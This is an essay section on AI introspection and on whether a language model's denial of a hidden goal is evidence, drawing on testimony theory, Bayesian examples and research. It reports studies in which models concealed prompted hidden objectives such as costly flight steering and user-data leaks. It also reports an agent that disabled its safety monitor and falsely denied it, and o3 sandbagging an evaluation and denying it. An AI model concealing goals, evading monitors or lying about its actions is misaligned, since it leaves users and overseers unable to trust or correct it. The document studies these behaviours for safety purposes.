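Changing a network's internals gives researchers evidence that conversation cannot, but it can also mislead them. Morris and Plunkett (2025) explain in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing* that when a researcher changes a state and the model then reports it correctly, the intervention may have caused the report without acting through the state. For example, fine-tuning on gambles could make a model take risks and separately teach it to call itself risk-seeking. Its report would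 be true even though its risk-taking played no part in producing it.

They consider the yes-or-no question in concept injection the best existing way around this. But a model might say yes only because that lets it mention the injected concept. One proposed check is to tell the model that the researcher sometimes injects thoughts about, say, rivers, and then inject bread. If the model's answer came only from a tendency to mention bread, that tendency would now favor saying no.

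The most direct evidence for a shared cause comes from *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau repeated the experiment with Macbeth and the other invented shoppers on Qwen3 32B, training it only on choices and testing it at different points. The model learned to follow the intended preferences well before it could describe its choices accurately. After 1,000 steps, its choices had a correlation of 0.82 with those preferences, but its reports had a correlation of only about 0.25 with its choices. After 3,000 steps, the figures were 0.92 and 0.83.

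The researchers removed the learned changes from successive layers and found that the later version depended on changes five or six layers earlier than the first version did. They suggest that the network can describe a preference only if the preference is available early enough in its layers. A test on the smaller Qwen3 14B supports this. The model described its preferences much better when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers than when they trained later layers too.

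They then trained 32 pairs of small adapters, each pair on the choices of one new character. In each pair, one adapter was added to the early version of the model and the other to the later version. For each adapter, they estimated how much every part contributed to choosing and to reporting, and compared the two patterns. The average similarity was 0.34 for adapters with accurate reports and 0.08 for those without. Reporting relied most on layer 38 in both groups. Choosing also relied most on layer 38 in the accurate group, but it relied most on layer 49 in the other group.

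The researchers checked whether these estimates reflected real causes by keeping only the parts that mattered most for one task and testing the adapter on the other. Accurate adapters needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to recover the same share of their effect. A researcher could run this comparison without understanding the report.

The scores of the two groups overlap, so the method cannot yet be used to judge a single model. Every accurate adapter in the comparison used the later version and every inaccurate one used the early version, so some of the difference in scores could come from the version. A fairer comparison would include accurate and inaccurate adapters on the same version.

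Circuit analysis can also look for the opposite pattern, in which a report fails while the rest still works. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, resetting the gates that hold back a "yes" made Gemma much less likely to report an injection. But when the researchers wrote the "yes" for it, Gemma could still name the concept in 46.2 percent of trials, compared with 57.7 percent before the reset. The information was largely still there, which fits a detector that is partly separate from what it detects. However, the experiment only separated reporting an injection from naming its concept, and did not test a habit.

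### Where mixed accounts are likely

Real models probably combine sources, in which case the tests will give intermediate results. If hiding the outputs in the invented case had lowered the correlation from 0.60 to 0.35, the forecasts would have explained about 12 percent of the variation in behaviour instead of 36 percent. Roughly two thirds of their success would then have depended on the visible outputs. Shares from different tests need not add up to 100 percent, because two sources can supply the same information.

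Models probably judge their confidence in more than one way. The models in the Delegate Game used both an internal signal and general ideas about which questions are hard. Concept injection may also involve more than one mechanism, if Lederman and Mahowald are right that models detect an injection in one way and name the injected concept in another.

The mixture can also change during training. Before any fine-tuning, the larger Qwen3 models described their choices for the invented shoppers better than chance, probably because common sense about washing machines and hotels guided both the choices and the descriptions. Training on random preferences destroyed this agreement, and in the 32-billion-weight model a new agreement later replaced it. A researcher who tested that model only before and after training would have found it fairly accurate both times and missed the change in the source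 of its accuracy.

Reasoning in writing also helped. With it, Qwen3 32B described its preferences comparatively well even at the stage where its immediate answers were poor. It may have written out trial choices and drawn conclusions from them, which would combine self-simulation with inference from outputs. Different accounts can therefore fit the same weights, depending on whether the model has to answer immediately.

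## When a model's testimony about its goals is evidence

Suppose that a travel company uses a language model to book flights, and a customer asks it whether it is trying to do anything besides find her a suitable fare. It answers that it isn't. She can't fine-tune the model or look at its activations, so she has to decide what the answer is worth. Taking the model's word for it relies on four premises:

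1. The model has a goal, or there is at least a fact about whether it has one.
2. It can tell what the goal is.
3. It says what it can tell.
4. Its words mean what she takes them to mean.

The second premise is about the model's competence, and the third is about its sincerity. If she is 90 percent sure of each premise, given the ones before it, she can be only about 66 percent sure of all four (0.9⁴). The answer may be true even if a premise fails, since a model that knows nothing about its goals can deny having a secret one and happen to be right. But then the answer gives her no new reason to believe it.

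### Whether a listener needs reasons

Philosophers disagree about whether people need reasons to believe what others tell them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony* traces the dispute to the eighteenth century. David Hume held that people trust witnesses because they have seen that reports usually match the facts. Thomas Reid pointed out that children trust others most when they have the least experience, and concluded that trust is innate and later restrained by experience. On views like Reid's, a listener may believe what she hears unless something counts against it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* that favours Reid's view, a traveller in a new country asks a stranger the way to her hotel and seems justified in believing his answer although she knows nothing about him.

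Reid's argument does not apply well to a language model. It assumes that God or nature has disposed people to tell the truth, to believe what they hear and to sense when someone is untrustworthy. A model's disposition to tell the truth comes from its training, and people developed their sense of whom to trust by dealing with other people. A machine could be perfectly reliable, but someone has to find out whether a particular model is.

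Fricker (1994) argues in *Against Gullibility* that a speaker is trustworthy about a statement if she is sincere in making it and competent on the subject, where competence means that if she sincerely asserted the statement, it would be true. Fricker thinks listeners should always assess both, though they need not investigate every stranger. They may assume sincerity as long as they stay alert for signs of deceit, but they may assume competence only on subjects where people are nearly always right, such as what they had for breakfast, where they work and what they like.

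A model's goals seem to be among the basic facts about a speaker that listeners may assume the speaker reports sincerely and competently. However, Fricker argues that listeners may assume this only because people do tend to be sincere and right about such facts. If speakers were often wrong about themselves, listeners could no longer assume they were competent to report such facts.

Language models seem to be speakers of that kind. *Strangers to Themselves* found that their descriptions of their own behaviour are a poor guide to what they do. Even when the researchers presented each situation as a conflict between values the model claimed to hold, its answers had an average correlation of only 0.09 with its behaviour. The average measured behaviour of the other models, which can be found without asking the tested model anything, reached 0.53. These figures concern how often models do things,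 and a model might know what it is trying to achieve without knowing how often it lies under pressure. But the customer wants to know the model's goal because of what it might do with her booking, and the model's knowledge of its goal would be of little use to her if it did not help to predict that.

The assumption of sincerity is also doubtful. Fricker expects listeners to pick up signs of lying from a speaker's tone and manner, but a typed answer has no tone of voice. This may matter less than it seems, because Michaelian's *In defence of gullibility* (2010) argues from research on lie detection that monitoring people for such signs works no better than trusting them blindly.

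Some of the reasons for doubting human witnesses also apply to models. Hume, quoted in an Internet Infidels essay on miracles, distrusts witnesses who contradict one another or "have an interest in what they affirm". Developers can check for contradictions by putting the same question to many copies of a model. A model can also have an interest in what it says, since denying a goal that its developers would remove if they knew about it helps the model to achieve that goal.

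Richard Moran offers a different account in *Getting Told and Being Believed*. A speaker who tells someone something takes responsibility for its truth, and Moran thinks this gives the listener a reason to believe it that is unlike ordinary evidence. Schmitt, in *The Assurance View of Testimony*, reads Moran as saying that the assurance always gives the listener some reason, but a good one only if the speaker is sincere and formed the belief responsibly. The listener therefore still needs the second and third premises.

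A common objection to Moran's account is that someone who overhears the conversation has just as much reason to believe the speaker, even though the speaker gave her no assurance. An auditor who reads the customer's chat afterwards is in that position. It is also unclear how a model could take responsibility for a statement. Its developer could promise to compensate customers whom the model misleads, but that would be a reason to trust the developer rather than the model.

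The fourth premise rarely causes trouble between people who share a language. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a case in which it does. Aliens drop a notebook that describes, in what looks like English, hungry tigers eating the aliens' friends. The reader has no grounds for assuming that the words mean what they mean on Earth. A language model learned its English from people, so it is reasonably safe to assume that "the cheapest flight" has its usual meaning when the model uses it. The same assumption is less safe for "I want", because the people who wrote the training text used it for human wants.

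### What a denial is worth

Fricker recommends judging a statement by asking what best explains why the speaker made it. When an assistant denies having a hidden goal, a good explanation is that it was trained to say so. If training would have produced the same denial whether or not the assistant had such a goal, the denial is no evidence either way.

Bayes' rule turns this into numbers. Suppose that 5 percent of models like this one have a hidden goal. A model with the goal denies it 95 percent of the time, and a model without one denies it 99 percent of the time. After a denial, the probability of a hidden goal is

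P(goal | denial) = (0.95 × 0.05) / (0.95 × 0.05 + 0.99 × 0.95) ≈ 0.048

The customer's estimate has fallen from 5 percent to 4.8 percent. The table compares this guarded model with a candid one, which would deny a hidden goal only 20 percent of the time. All the figures are invented.

| Kind of model | Denies when it has the goal | Denies when it has none | Probability of a goal after a denial | Probability of a goal after an admission |
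|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guarded | 95% | 99% | 4.8% | 21% |
| Candid | 20% | 99% | 1.1% | 81% |

The two kinds of model use the same words to deny a goal, but the candid model's denial cuts the probability that it has the goal to about a fifth of what it was. A denial is good evidence only if a model with the goal would probably have admitted it. To find out whether it would have, the customer needs results from tests of similar models known to have hidden goals.

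An admission is informative even from a guarded model, because guarded models with a hidden goal are five times as likely to make one as those without. This depends on how rare false admissions are. If guarded models without a hidden goal also admitted to one 5 percent of the time, an admission would not change the probability that the model has a hidden goal. If candid models without one did so 10 percent of the time, an admission would raise that probability only to about 30 percent.

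Asking again doesn't help much. If ten denials from a guarded model were independent, they would lower the probability that it has the goal to 3.4 percent, but they aren't independent, because the same weights produce all ten. Whatever led the model to deny the goal the first time will usually lead it to do so again.

### What a goal could be

The calculation assumed that a model either has a hidden goal or doesn't. But whether it has one can depend on whether "goal" means an internal representation that steers the model's outputs towards an outcome or a pattern in the model's behaviour.

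Fricker sketches something like the pattern view for people. She finds it plausible that a description of someone's beliefs and desires is true if it fits everything the person does, under the right rules of interpretation. But checking this requires all the data, and a listener who has heard a few remarks has very little of it. A model's policy covers every possible text, so its developers will never have all the data either.

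Suppose the travel company's model keeps booking American Airlines when other airlines are far cheaper. It may be trying to send business to American, or it may be taking the first flight on an alphabetical list. If a goal is a pattern in behaviour, testers can reorder the list and change the prices. The model's behaviour fits the goal if it still books American, but not if it switches to whichever airline is now listed first. If a goal is an internal representation, researchers would need to find something in the activations that represents flying with American as the outcome to bring about, and show that removing it changes the bookings.

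The vectors that Kutsyk and Zieliński extract for learned habits come close to such a representation, but the researchers note that a vector may capture only the most salient concept behind the behaviour. A concept alone is not a goal, because a network could represent American Airlines just as strongly if it were avoiding the company.

The two views can disagree about the same model. A model might represent an aim that it will act on only in circumstances that have never come up, so its behaviour so far doesn't show it. Or a dozen unrelated habits might together lead a model to favour American Airlines, even though its network doesn't represent that aim. "I try to book American" would then be true if a goal is a pattern of behaviour and false if it is a representation.

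A model could report a pattern in its behaviour or an internal representation of a goal, but it would need different abilities to report each accurately. To report the pattern, it would have to know how it behaves across many prompts, which current models predict poorly. To report the representation, it would have to detect an internal state and know that the state affects its choices. A goal from training would be hard to detect because it would be part of the model's normal state. The customer cares mainly about the pattern, since it determines which flight she gets. A developer worried about untested circumstances has more reason to care about the representation, because it could exist before the behaviour appears.

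A model may also have no goal on either view. It might be cautious with money, agreeable with users and careless with code without pursuing any one outcome. Such a model will still answer fluently when asked what its goal is. If it says "My goal is to be helpful", it is not lying about its real goal, because it has none.

### What a listener may believe on each account

How strongly a model's sincere report about its goals counts as evidence depends on where the report came from. The table uses the example of a model reporting that its goal is to find customers the cheapest suitable flight.

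| Source of the report | What the listener may believe | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Inference from outputs | The bookings the model has in front of it fit that goal | Any goal those bookings would not show |
| Generic knowledge | Booking assistants usually have that goal, or say they do | Anything specific to this model |
| Self-simulation | It would choose the cheap flight in the case it simulated | Why it would, and what it would do in other cases |
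| Inner monitoring | Some state to do with cheap flights is present now | Whether that state drives its bookings |
| Shared cause | Training strengthened a concept that affects both its bookings and its description of them | Whether it pursues cheapness, and what it does if a trigger appears |

None of these sources gives direct access to the model's goal. The evidence so far suggests that models answer ordinary questions mostly from generic knowledge, so such an answer tells the customer little she could not have guessed before asking. A reassuring answer is even weaker evidence because of the flattering bias.

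Self-simulation would be more useful if she asked about choices instead of goals. She could ask which flight the model would book if American cost 200 dollars more, then change the price and the order of the flights. Several such answers could support a conclusion about the pattern in its choices, though she could get the same information by making the requests and looking at the bookings. If the model makes its report true by acting on it, she is relying on a commitment and needs to know how often the model keeps its commitments.

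A model's report can be good evidence even if the model doesn't know that the report is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia discusses a creationist teacher who does not believe in evolution but teaches it accurately from the textbook. Her pupils can apparently learn from her that evolution happened, although she doesn't know it herself. A shared cause could make a model's report informative in a similar way. If the same change in training reliably produces both a preference for American Airlines and the sentence "I prefer American", a listener can learn about the preference from the sentence, whether or not the model knows its own policy. The listener does need evidence that the preference and the sentence occur together in models like this one.

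### Training models to confess

A model's false report about its goal may come from ignorance or dishonesty. To study dishonesty alone, researchers need to be sure the model has information about its goal, and the simplest way to do that is to write the goal into the prompt.

Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 a hidden objective in each of four tasks. In one, the model booked flights for conference visitors while secretly using only American Airlines, at much greater expense. In another, it planned a day trip while sharing the user's location indefinitely with an outside email address. In the other two, it tutored the user while trying to get their email address or to send them a suspicious link. The system prompt included an instruction to keep the hidden objective strictly confidential. After the task, which ran for 20 to 150 turns, the researchers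 asked the model whether it had a hidden objective.

GPT-4.1 never admitted to a hidden objective. Its denials were therefore worthless as evidence, since it gave the same answer with and without one.

The researchers then fine-tuned the model on much simpler conversations. They wrote 385 school-level factual questions and used each one twice, once with the assistant answering correctly and once with it answering falsely. In both versions, the user then asks whether the answer was true, and the assistant answers honestly. The 770 examples contain no hidden objectives or instructions to conceal anything.

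After this training, the model usually admitted to its hidden objective when asked directly. Li and colleagues measured this with the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The score combines recall, the share of hidden objectives that the model admits to, and precision, the share of its admissions that are true. It rose from 0 to 0.98, and false admissions occurred at most 1 percent of the time. Half of the transcripts had a hidden objective, so a score of 0.98 corresponds roughly to admitting 97 percent of the objectives with 1 percent false admissions. If those rates held for the customer's model, which has a 5 percent chance of having a hidden goal, a denial would lower that probability to 0.2 percent and an admission would raise it to 84 percent.

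The model's answers also revealed what the objectives were. The researchers split each objective into three details, questioned the model ten times about each transcript, and counted a detail as recovered if it came up in at least half the attempts. They recovered between 28 and 100 percent of the details, depending on the task, compared with none before the training. Giving the model a harmless second objective to use as a cover story made no difference in three of the four tasks.

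The result is striking for so little training, but it concerns whether the model will honestly report its objective far more than whether it can work out what that objective is. The model did not have to discover its objective, because the prompt contained it. Its admissions also did not depend on whether it had carried out the objective, which it did in 45 to 100 percent of cases, depending on the task. Li and colleagues conclude that their method reveals what a model was told to do, regardless of whether it did it. That is valuable to someone who suspects that a third party has tampered with the prompt, but it is weaker evidence about goals that come from training.

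Although the trained model confessed to its hidden objectives, it completed them and evaded a monitoring model about as often as before. A developer could therefore have a model that is honest about an objective and still pursues it.

The experiment also illustrates the premise about words. Questions about harm worked worst, partly because some of the objectives, such as booking overpriced flights, were undesirable but not obviously harmful. A model could honestly deny having done harm and admit to a hidden objective in the same conversation. The researchers also suspect that post-training makes models more reluctant to call themselves "harmful" or "unsafe" than "non-compliant".

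*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) studies secrets stored in a model's weights rather than its prompt. It fine-tunes models to use a fact, such as the user's gender, but deny knowing it when asked. Because the models use the fact in their other answers, an outsider can tell that they have the information without relying on what they say. No one has an equally simple check for a goal, since a model may not act on it during a test.

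Examples of honest confessions are also hard to write for unknown goals. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) produced some of its examples by showing a model a system prompt that called for deception, together with a dishonest answer, and asking for a new answer that disclosed the deceptive instructions. This works because the model can read the instructions. Nobody can write the correct confession for a goal that emerged in training without anyone intending it, so developers have to hope that honesty about known secrets extends to unknown ones.

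Some evidence comes from models that acquired a secret in training. Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to have a hidden objective, and Li and colleagues report that partial hints of it emerged when the start of the model's answer was written for it. Kutsyk and Zieliński describe Split Personality Training, which adds an "honest persona" to the model as a separate adapter. After the model answers, the adapter reviews the answer and ends with a pass or a fail. In an auditing game from Anthropic, a test in which investigators look for what a model's trainers have hidden in it, the method detected the problem 96 percent of the time.

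Making a model more honest can't reveal something it doesn't know. Kutsyk and Zieliński point out that methods for eliciting honesty assume that the model has the hidden information and sometimes reports it. Pressing a model for an answer it doesn't have may produce an invented one. In the cases where introspection adapters failed almost completely, more than 95 percent of their answers described a habit the model did not have. Asking repeatedly and taking the majority answer would not have caught these errors, because they were so consistent.

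### A false denial outside the laboratory

Models have also made false statements about their own actions in real work. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that an agent moving a program to a new version disconnected the program from a safety monitor to match a reference copy, then told the user that it had not removed the monitor.

We cannot tell from the false statement alone which premise failed. The agent may have concealed what it knew, lost track of one change among many in a long task, or not counted leaving the monitor out of the new version as removing it. Ignorance seems less likely because, as ABC News reports, the agent had considered whether to preserve the safeguards and had taken a routine coding instruction as permission to weaken them. OpenAI suggested that the behaviour could be harmless over-persistence, but said it did not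 yet have a "satisfying explanation".

*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* cites a case in which OpenAI's o3 deliberately did badly on a fictional safety evaluation and then denied it. Investigators can check such a denial against a record of what the model did. A goal leaves no such record, so a false denial of a goal would be much harder to catch.

### Self-reports as leads

Developers can still benefit from asking models about their goals. Suppose they question 1,000 guarded models, 50 of which have a hidden goal. On average, 2.5 of the 50 will admit it, and 9.5 of the other 950 will report a hidden goal they don't have. If the developers investigate these 12, about one investigation in five will find a hidden goal, compared with one in twenty if they choose models at random. If the models were candid instead, the developers would investigate about 50 and find 40 of the 50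 hidden goals. Treating the other models as cleared would be dangerous, because with guarded models it would miss more than 47 of the 50.

An admission also makes the investigation easier by giving testers a specific goal to check for. Otherwise, they would have to guess which of countless goals a booking model might have. If the model says it favours American Airlines, they can go straight to the test with reordered flights and changed prices, and they lose only an afternoon if the admission is false.

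The way developers ask makes a difference. Li and colleagues had the most success when they followed a multiple-choice question with open ones, which let the model build on its first honest answer. When they dropped the opening question and asked in a more open way, the model denied and refused more often. Blandfort and Pawar found that asking models which of two situations was more likely to make them misbehave gave a correlation of 0.22 with their behaviour, better than asking about rates directly. The improvement may come from general knowledge of AI, but accuracy matters more than the source of the information when developers are choosing what to test first.

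Developers can also destroy this kind of evidence. If they respond to each admission by training the model not to make it, without removing the goal, the model will deny its goals more often and its denials will be weaker evidence. To know how reliable its admissions and denials are, developers need to keep testing the current version of the model with goals they have planted themselves, and to count false admissions as well as failures to admit the planted goals.

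How much checking is enough depends on the stakes. Fricker notes that people are less willing to accept a statement without checking when a lot depends on its truth. The customer risks overpaying for a flight, and she can look up the fare on another website. A company about to give the same model control of its bank account has much more to lose, and should not count the model's denial of a hidden goal as a safeguard.
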